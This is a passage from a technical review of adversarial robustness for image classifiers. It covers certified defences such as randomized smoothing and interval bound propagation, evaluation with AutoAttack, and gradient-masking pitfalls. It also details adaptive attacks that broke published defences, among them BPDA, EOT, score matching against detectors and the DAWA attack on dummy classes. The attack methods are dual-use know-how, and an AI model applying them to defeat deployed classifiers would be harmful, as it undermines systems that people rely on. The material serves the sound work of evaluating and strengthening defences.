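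Under this condition, Li, Zhang and colleagues proved an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when the dimension d is high enough. That corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for images of any size, or about 2.6/255 with σ = 0.5. The proof needs a modified Gaussian noise whose length varies more than usual, and they showed that ordinary Gaussian noise cannot make the radius grow this fast. No finite number of samples can show that a network makes no mistakes, and allowing for sampling error removes most of the growth with d.

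The measured gains are smaller. With 100,000 noisy copies split equally between the two distributions, double sampling raised the certified accuracy of a noise-trained ImageNet network from 47.0% to 48.4% at radius 0.5 and from 13.7% to 18.7% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 4.1% to 6.4% at radius 2.0. But Cohen and colleagues had already reached 19% on ImageNet at that radius with ordinary noise and the ordinary certificate. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the modified noise gives no overall advantage yet, and suggest that training designed for double sampling might change this.

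Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments and confirmed the gains with the modified noise. They then tried ordinary Gaussian noise. At radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, the standard certificate covered 24.2% of CIFAR-10 images and double sampling covered 23.4%. With the modified noise, double sampling covered only 17.5%. Double sampling avoids the theoretical barrier, but it has not yet produced a better defence.

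A system can also report a larger radius by discarding the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and using the class shares among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that putting these shares into the usual formula can give a false certificate. If the system keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those vote for "cat", the reported share is 0.9, but the proof applies to the 9% of all copies that were both kept and labelled "cat". An attack can also change how many copies the system keeps, which the 0.9 does not reflect.

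In the simplest example, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The system labels noisy values below −1 as A and those above 1 as B, and discards the rest. For an input of −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the shares of all votes, 18.4% for A and 13.6% for B, gives the correct radius of 0.1.

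Khilji and colleagues found the same error in released code for a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept only noisy copies with a confidence above 0.9. At radius 0.5, the faulty calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.07%, while a valid one gave 32.02%. Smoothing without the filter certified 39.17%. For 12 of 128 images chosen in advance, they confirmed that the filtered classifier's answer changed inside the claimed radius.

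Filtered votes can give a valid certificate for some filters. If the set of accepted inputs is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the usual formula remains correct. For some other filters, a limit on how widely the accepted noise spreads gives a valid radius. With one such filter, this method certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the calculation from all votes. Unfiltered smoothing again did best, with 948. Neither result overcomes the dimension limit.

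### Stability, correctness and chance

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same under small perturbations, but the prediction may still be wrong. CERTIFY never uses the true label, so a picture of a wolf that the network consistently calls a dog can have a large certified radius. Certified accuracy accounts for correctness, but developers can measure it only on labelled test images. A user who receives one prediction and its radius can tell how stable the prediction is, but not whether it is correct.

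With the usual error probability of 0.001, up to about 1,000 of every million certified images could have a radius that is too large. That probability applies to a single run, so it no longer holds if someone repeats the procedure and keeps the largest radius. With 100 attempts on one image, the chance that at least one radius is too large could be almost 10%.

A certificate gives no guarantee outside its radius, and many inconspicuous changes fall outside it. Brightening every value of an ImageNet picture by ten levels is a change of ℓ2 length 15, thirty times the radius of 0.5. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and changes each value there by half its range has a length of 19. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that the usual norm-based definition leaves out such visible patches, as well as attacks that replace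 the whole image.

Attackers can obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered images in ways that were large in norm but smooth and natural-looking, and that made the classifier assign the wrong label with a large certified radius. This does not contradict any proof, because the altered image lies outside the original's certified radius and has a radius of its own. But it means that a large radius is not evidence that an image is unaltered, and a system that treats a large radius as a sign of reliability could rate the attacked image as more reliable than the original.

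### Rounding errors

The smoothing proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In exact arithmetic, the same noisy image could have come from either the original or the attacked picture. After rounding, the last digits of a noisy value can reveal which number the noise was added to, and a base classifier could respond to those digits. Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that such a classifier can receive a certificate even though an adversarial example lies inside the certified radius. For images with a fixed set of brightness levels, they also proposed a sound way to generate the noise, which takes about as long as the standard method and gives very similar radii for ordinary classifiers. The rounding problem matters most when someone deliberately builds a network to get false certificates.

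Rounding can also affect the calculated radius. Double sampling relies on numerical integrals, so Li, Zhang and colleagues allowed for an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in each and always assumed the less favourable value. In one experiment, Khilji and colleagues rounded every step from vote counts to radii in the safe direction. They note that this does not cover errors in generating the noise or running the network.

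### Uneven effects on classes

Smoothing can harm some classes much more than others. Suppose the input is one number and the base classifier returns B between −1 and 1 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns B only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, the range shrinks to about half its original width, and with σ = 1.5 it disappears. The smoothed classifier then returns A even near the middle of B's original range, possibly with a certificate.

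The same happens to any class that occupies a small region surrounded by others, because most of the noisy samples fall outside that region. *Trust, But Verify* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), a survey of smoothing methods, describes a proof by Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues that decision regions shrink in this way and that accuracy becomes uneven across classes. Training on noisy images does not fully solve the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend avoiding very large values of σ and fitting the training noise to the geometry of the data. Average certified accuracy can hide differences between classes, so developers should also report certified accuracy for each class.

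### Certificates without random noise

Deterministic certified training avoids sampling and can work with the ℓ∞ norm directly. Its basic tool, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range of values each input could take and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer.

Take a network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5 and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network answers "cat" if the score a − 2b − 0.4 is positive. Here a is 1.1 and b is 0.1, so the score is 0.5. To certify the answer for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

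1. The first input can lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and the second between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Neuron a can therefore lie between 1.0 and 1.2. Neuron b can lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. The lowest possible score is at least 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. It is positive, so no allowed change can alter the answer.

With a budget of 0.1, the ranges are 0.9 to 1.3 for a and 0 to 0.3 for b. The lower bound on the score is now −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the answer, even though the true minimum is 0.1 and the answer is safe. The bound is too low because IBP combined the lowest a, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest b, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single input can satisfy both. In this example, IBP certifies budgets up to 0.083, while the network is safe up to 0.125.

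Such errors build up over many layers, and the ranges for an ordinary deep network become too wide to prove anything. Certified training therefore calculates the loss from the worst scores the ranges allow, which encourages weights that keep the ranges narrow. Restricting the weights in this way also reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

Adversarial training has the opposite weakness, since it produces a network that is more accurate but hard to certify. An attack finds a lower bound on the worst-case loss and IBP gives an upper bound, so recent methods train on a mixture of the two. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to match the teacher's class scores on attacked images, while an IBP term keeps it certifiable. Matching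 class scores gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching the teacher's internal features. The method's record results are for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

Gains of a few points can come from better tuning alone. *CTBench* (2025) retrained the main methods for deterministic certification with comparable schedules, carefully chosen settings and the same certification procedure. Almost all beat their published results, often by as much as the gain typically reported for a new method, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably. AD-CERT's comparison of class scores with features uses a common setup, so it is more convincing than a comparison with results from other papers.

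Another deterministic approach, used in LipNeXt, limits how much the whole network can amplify an ℓ2 change. These certificates require no voting, but they depend on the limit being correct. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) build a network from blocks that can each at most double a change, and state that the whole stack has the same limit. That does not follow, since two such blocks in a row could multiply a change by four. With ten blocks, their argument would support a radius about 500 times smaller than the one they use.

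Their comparison with other defences also looks unreliable. It lists two earlier deterministic networks with 57.7% and 60.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.25, while the much newer LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at the smaller, easier radius of 0.14.

### Choosing a certificate

Randomized smoothing is the better choice for ℓ2 changes when the network or the images are large and the user can run the network thousands of times per certificate. It also suits developers who want to keep an existing classifier. With uniform noise, it is a strong choice for ℓ1 changes.

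Training for deterministic certification suits smaller networks and ℓ∞ budgets, where converting from an ℓ2 radius loses most of the guarantee. It is also preferable when any probability of error is unacceptable, or when the answer is needed quickly, since an interval check takes only about twice the computation of an ordinary prediction. The developer has to train the network this way from the start and accept lower clean accuracy.

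Smoothing cannot at present provide a useful certificate for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on full-size ImageNet pictures. Adversarial training is the more practical defence there, although attacking it is the only way to estimate its robustness.

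## Testing a defence with standard attacks

Robust accuracy measured with a set of attacks is an upper estimate, because stronger attacks may find errors that those attacks missed. The 2019 paper that introduced bilateral adversarial training reported that one of its CIFAR-10 networks kept 58.6% accuracy under attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same network, they measured 29.35%.

### The test in order

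Much of the following procedure comes from the advice of Carlini and colleagues:

1. State the threat model, including the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, and keep every attack within it. An attack with a larger budget may be informative, but it does not refute the defence's claim.
2. Run PGD against the complete defence. Double the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling, then do the same with the number of random starts. Ten starts are a sensible minimum.
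3. Run AutoAttack. A network trained on PGD examples may have become unusually good at resisting PGD, so it needs a test with other attacks.
4. Add further attacks that use no gradients. Some of these use the network's class scores, and others only its final label. Also try adversarial examples made on a similar, undefended network.
5. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, PGD generally converges within 1,000 steps, though testers have occasionally needed a million. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image. Testers should accept this much computation, because few real attackers would have enough compute for 100 steps but not 1,000.

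Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, and the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the strongest at the time, did not pass them all.

### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack has no settings for the user to choose, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

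| Attack | How it searches | What it is good at catching |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Takes 100 steps that lower the correct class's probability, adjusting the step size as it goes | Defences that resist PGD only at a badly chosen step size |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | Takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | Networks so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes |
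| Targeted FAB | Looks for the shortest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Images on which the PGD searches get stuck |
| Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help | Networks whose gradients are useless |

The loss in the second attack is based on the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. In its basic form, the loss is

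DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4. The correct class has a probability of 0.95, and the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The DLR is still −0.5, and its gradient still gives the attack a direction to follow.

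Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences, at a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
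| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack hardly affected the second network, and FAB did not fool the last network on any image. Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack. On the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and cross-entropy up to 89.

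Croce and Hein adapted the set for defences that use randomness. The PGD attacks average 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. The adapted set leaves out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make them fail. On each of nine such defences, the adapted set found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and on seven it was much lower.

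### Why the combined figure can be lower

Suppose four attacks on the same 100 images leave robust accuracies of 62%, 58%, 60% and 55%. It would be a mistake to report 55%, because the images that survive the fourth attack may not survive the others. The attacks might divide the images like this:

| Images | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
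| 7 | succeeds | fails | fails | fails |
| 3 | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 9 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 31 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| **Robust accuracy** | **62%** | **58%** | **60%** | **55%** |

The model classifies only 48 images correctly under all four attacks, so the robust accuracy to report is 48%. The first attack is the weakest overall, but it succeeds on seven images where the other three fail. The four percentages alone are consistent with any combined robust accuracy from 0% to 55%, so testers have to record the result for each image.

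The difference is often small. For PGD training in the table of defences above, the combined figure is only 0.24 points below that for the best single attack. For bilateral adversarial training, it is 1.84 points below.

### RobustBench's entry rules

A fixed test can be fair only to defences on which its attacks work properly. For this reason, Croce and colleagues accept a model on the RobustBench leaderboard only if it meets three conditions:

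- Its output must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input. A defence that rounds the input can have zero gradients everywhere, which leaves attackers with weaker gradient-free methods or with an attack built specially for it.
- It must always give the same answer to the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also means that robust accuracy needs a different definition.
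- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The second rule also excludes randomized smoothing. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded types of defence.

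Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard marks entries without weights as unverified, and the organisers may remove these entries. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard also lists that lower figure.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all network, even though the network meets the rules. The network's output jumps as the input changes, so its gradients are of little help in finding attacks, and Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached.

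### Three ways to hide a gradient

All of these problems are forms of gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from attacks without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Both 0.66 and 0.67 become 0.7, so a small change has no effect and the measured gradient is zero. The remedy is a differentiable stand-in, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the network's output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If g is the defence's processing step and g(x)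 is close to x, the simplest stand-in treats g as if it changed nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more of them.

Thermometer encoding was one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke this way. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. A model trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The developers had trained the model with the encoding against a weaker attack, and it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

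Random gradients occur when the defence changes the input or the network at random. A gradient from one random draw may not help against the next. The remedy is to average the gradients over many draws, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation. One ImageNet defence randomly resized each picture and added a border of random width. Its developers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they said an attack over many more random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

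Vanishing and exploding gradients typically come from defences that process an image through many rounds of computation. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains. The remedy is reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence's processing step g leaves its outputs alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z)

The search then runs over z, and the gradient no longer has to pass through g.

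Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST image with the closest picture a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. They found some, but the real Defense-GAN only approximates the closest picture, and its errors disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

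### The case study of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine uncertified defences at a leading conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients:

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
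| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

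The rows use different datasets and budgets, so they do not form a ranking. The figures are for each defence alone, without the adversarial training that some developers added. The third method detects adversarial examples, and its developers did not intend it as a defence.

Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. Attacks on PGD-trained networks succeeded on some images, as expected when gradients are useful, but did not reduce accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Mądry and colleagues had run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Cascade adversarial training held up only because its developers had claimed just 16% accuracy at the smaller budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps more than 70%.

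### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with full access.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can then do better than guessing.
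- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The original test results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. A white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples generated on another network left only 67%.

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but some researchers came to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence does not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported that parametric noise injection masks gradients even though its developers found none of the five signs in their tests. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add.

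Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, a network without noise had 50.94% accuracy, and one with noise in its weights had 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below that of the network without noise. The noise probably weakened every gradient attack without changing which attack did best, so comparing the attacks showed nothing unusual.

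Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks for gradient masking, but say that even this may not catch every case. AutoAttack can also miss it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of test methods, describes later findings that TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and values of β, and that the margin decomposition attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

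### What to report

A robustness claim should be specific enough for someone else to disprove. It should state the dataset, the network, the threat model, the attack, and both robust and clean accuracy. It should also give the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training, so readers can tell how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

The full report should also include:

- every attack, with its number of steps, step size and random starts
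- the combined result, counted image by image
- a curve of robust accuracy against the budget, extended until accuracy reaches zero
- the result of an adaptive attack, designed for this particular defence
- the code and the trained weights
- for a defence that can refuse to answer, how often it refuses unaltered inputs

Comparisons with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since found. If a paper reported 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the correct figure is 80%.

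### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary guide to attacks and defences. NIST recommends testing with strong adaptive attacks and says that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. It recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together and plotting one against the other, because a gain in one may hide a loss in the other. NIST notes that results from different papers are often impossible to compare, and calls for more standard benchmarks.

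The EU's AI Act is binding but much less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, AI systems the Act classes as high-risk must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but the article does not explicitly require them to state its accuracy under attack. It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but names no test, budget or minimum score. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

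The Act also uses different terms from researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. Nolte et al. examine this mismatch in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and find shortcomings in the provisions. There is still time to develop tests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

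## Attacks designed for a particular defence

Standard attacks search for an input on which some other class outscores the correct one. A defence may withstand these attacks and still be weak, because it hides the gradient, rejects the inputs the search produces, or changes what counts as a wrong answer. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads the paper and the code, works out which part of the defence provides the protection, and writes an objective to target it.

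In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks tailored to each of thirteen defences accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on every one they chose. All thirteen were substantially weaker than claimed, and the attacks needed no new techniques. The developers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

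Nearly all the original papers included adaptive attacks, whereas almost none did in 2017. But developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. According to Tramèr and colleagues' case notes, three of the thirteen defences had no real adaptive test: a filter based on the Fourier transform, a new training loss, and an ensemble of low-precision networks.

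### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Their comparison with AutoAttack supports this. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same defences, and two of these kept some accuracy against AutoAttack but almost none against a tailored attack. For example, AutoAttack left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, while the tailored attack left one such network with 0.16%. AutoAttack also cannot directly test a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, because it does not optimise its adversarial examples to avoid rejection.

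### A network full of jumps

A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer, the top tenth in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the class scores jump. These jumps are meant to deprive attackers of useful gradients. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

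The developers had assumed that an attack that doesn't use gradients must be weaker than one that does. They tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, but such examples often fail to transfer. They didn't try any attack that queried the defended network directly, and they stopped their gradient attacks after 20 to 40 steps.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, with adversarial examples turning up apparently by chance. A plot of the loss near an image showed flat stretches separated by jumps, so the slope at a single point didn't indicate which way the loss rose over a larger distance. They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

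Adversarial training alone gives a network of this design more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding the defence removed nearly all of the robustness. This probably happened because the attack used during training relied on the same useless gradients, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

### A detector that adversarial examples could imitate

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence, tries to detect adversarial examples by measuring how far the predicted class leads another class before and after adding noise to the image. If the lead shrinks by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

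Suppose the threshold is 3. A normal photograph of a cat might have a lead of 8 that falls to 7 under noise, a drop of 1, so the system accepts it. PGD makes the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so the lead might fall from 30 to 12, a drop of 18. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the decision boundary, where a lead of 0.5 might fall to −4, a drop of 4.5. The system rejects the PGD image because the network is too confident in it, and rejects the other because its classification has too little resistance to noise.

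The developers had tested a version of PGD that averaged its gradients over the noise. This made the examples more resistant to noise, but they were still too confident. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They took an ordinary photograph x_t from another class and searched for a perturbed image x′ with the same class scores z:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

If an adversarial image has the same scores as a normal cat photograph, its top score also leads the others by a normal amount. An attack that matched scores in this way always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attack images. A stronger setting of the defence, which combined ten kinds of noise and ran the network thousands of times per image, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged its score-matching objective over the noise, detection fell to zero.

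Tramèr and colleagues expect matching scores to work less well if the classifier behind the detector were adversarially trained, because small perturbations can rarely make such a network respond internally as it would to an input from another class.

### An objective that rewarded the wrong change

Asymmetrical adversarial training looked much stronger. It trains a separate detector for each class to give low scores to attacked images of other classes. In one version, the system predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The design does not mask gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks.

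The test was flawed because the developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes without taking the correct class's score into account. Suppose the "dog" detector gives a picture of a dog a score of 3 and the "cat" detector gives it 1. One perturbation raises these scores to 7 and 5, and another changes them to 1 and 2. The original attack would select the first perturbation because it produces the higher "cat" score, but only the second changes the answer to "cat".

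The replacement takes each wrong class t in turn and maximises

h_t(x′) − (highest score of any other detector)

where h_t is the score of the detector for class t. Once class t is in the lead, the attack raises its score further so that the system does not reject the image. At a setting where the system rejects 5% of normal images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. A second version of the defence, which uses the detectors to check an ordinary classifier, fell from 30% to 11%.

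Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think 37% is close to the defence's true accuracy under attack, though without a certificate they cannot rule out a better attack. Ordinary PGD training achieves more than 37%.

### How much each defence kept

A tailored attack can reduce a defence to almost nothing, remove part of its gain, or lower its accuracy by only a few points. None of the thirteen defences belongs in the last group. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a budget of about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where the budget was 0.01:

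| Defence | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Near zero |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Near zero |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Near zero |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | Near zero |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Part kept |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Part kept, but worse than adversarial training alone |
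| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% | Part kept, but worse than PGD training |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Almost no gain over its base network |

Some of the failures had simple causes. The diverse ensemble, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, had been tested only against ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three repetitions cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced the accuracy to zero.

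The code for the error-correcting defence computed its class scores through a chain of operations that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those operations and using a better loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated targeted attacks brought it below 5%. The developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every picture grey. They had taken the shape of their curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking.

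Defences in the middle group need to be compared with their base networks. Mixup Inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Its developers attacked it by computing several perturbations and then averaging them. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole blending process, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The base network, trained with a form of adversarial training, had 42.5% accuracy without blending. The defence therefore added at most 1.4 points, rather than the 14 or so it had appeared to add.

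ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered its accuracy from 35% to 15%. Unlike the other preprocessing defences, ME-Net seems to have helped slightly. Its classifier kept about 10% accuracy even when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it without the reconstruction step, so training on damaged images had made it slightly more robust.

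### Dummy classes that absorb the attack

Newer defences can fail in the same ways. DUCAT, proposed in 2024, gives the network two outputs for each class. On CIFAR-10, for example, the dog class has a "dog" output and a "dummy dog" output. Training steers clean pictures of dogs to "dog" and attacked ones to "dummy dog". When the network is in use, either output counts as "dog". This design was meant to avoid the usual loss of accuracy on clean images, since the network no longer has to put clean and attacked images in the same class.

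An ordinary attack lowers the "dog" score and raises whichever other score is easiest to raise. In a network trained this way, that is usually "dummy dog". For example, the attack might change the scores for "dog", "dummy dog" and "cat" from 5, 3 and 2 to 1, 6 and 2. "Dummy dog" then has the highest score, but the system reports it as "dog", so its answer doesn't change.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote down what the attacker really needs. If y is the correct class, K the number of real classes and z the scores, the attack succeeds only when

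max(z_y, z_(y+K)) < highest score among all the other outputs

Their attack pushes both scores down at once, with weights that depend on which is higher:

α · L(y) + (1 − α) · L(y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_(y+K))))

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, computed as if the given output were the correct one. The attack first rescales the scores to avoid rounding errors that can make its gradient vanish. The constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts between the two targets. With c = 2, a real class that leads its dummy by 1 gets 88% of the weight, and one that trails by 1 gets 12%. Moderate values of c worked better than switching abruptly from one target to the other, and a value of about 2 worked best on one of the networks.

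The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with DUCAT added to three kinds of adversarial training:

| Training combined with DUCAT | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

On CIFAR-100, the PGD-trained version's robust accuracy fell from 25.20% to 10.55%. AutoAttack was limited by its objective rather than by too little computation. It used 4,900 steps, but DAWA reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network further within three steps.

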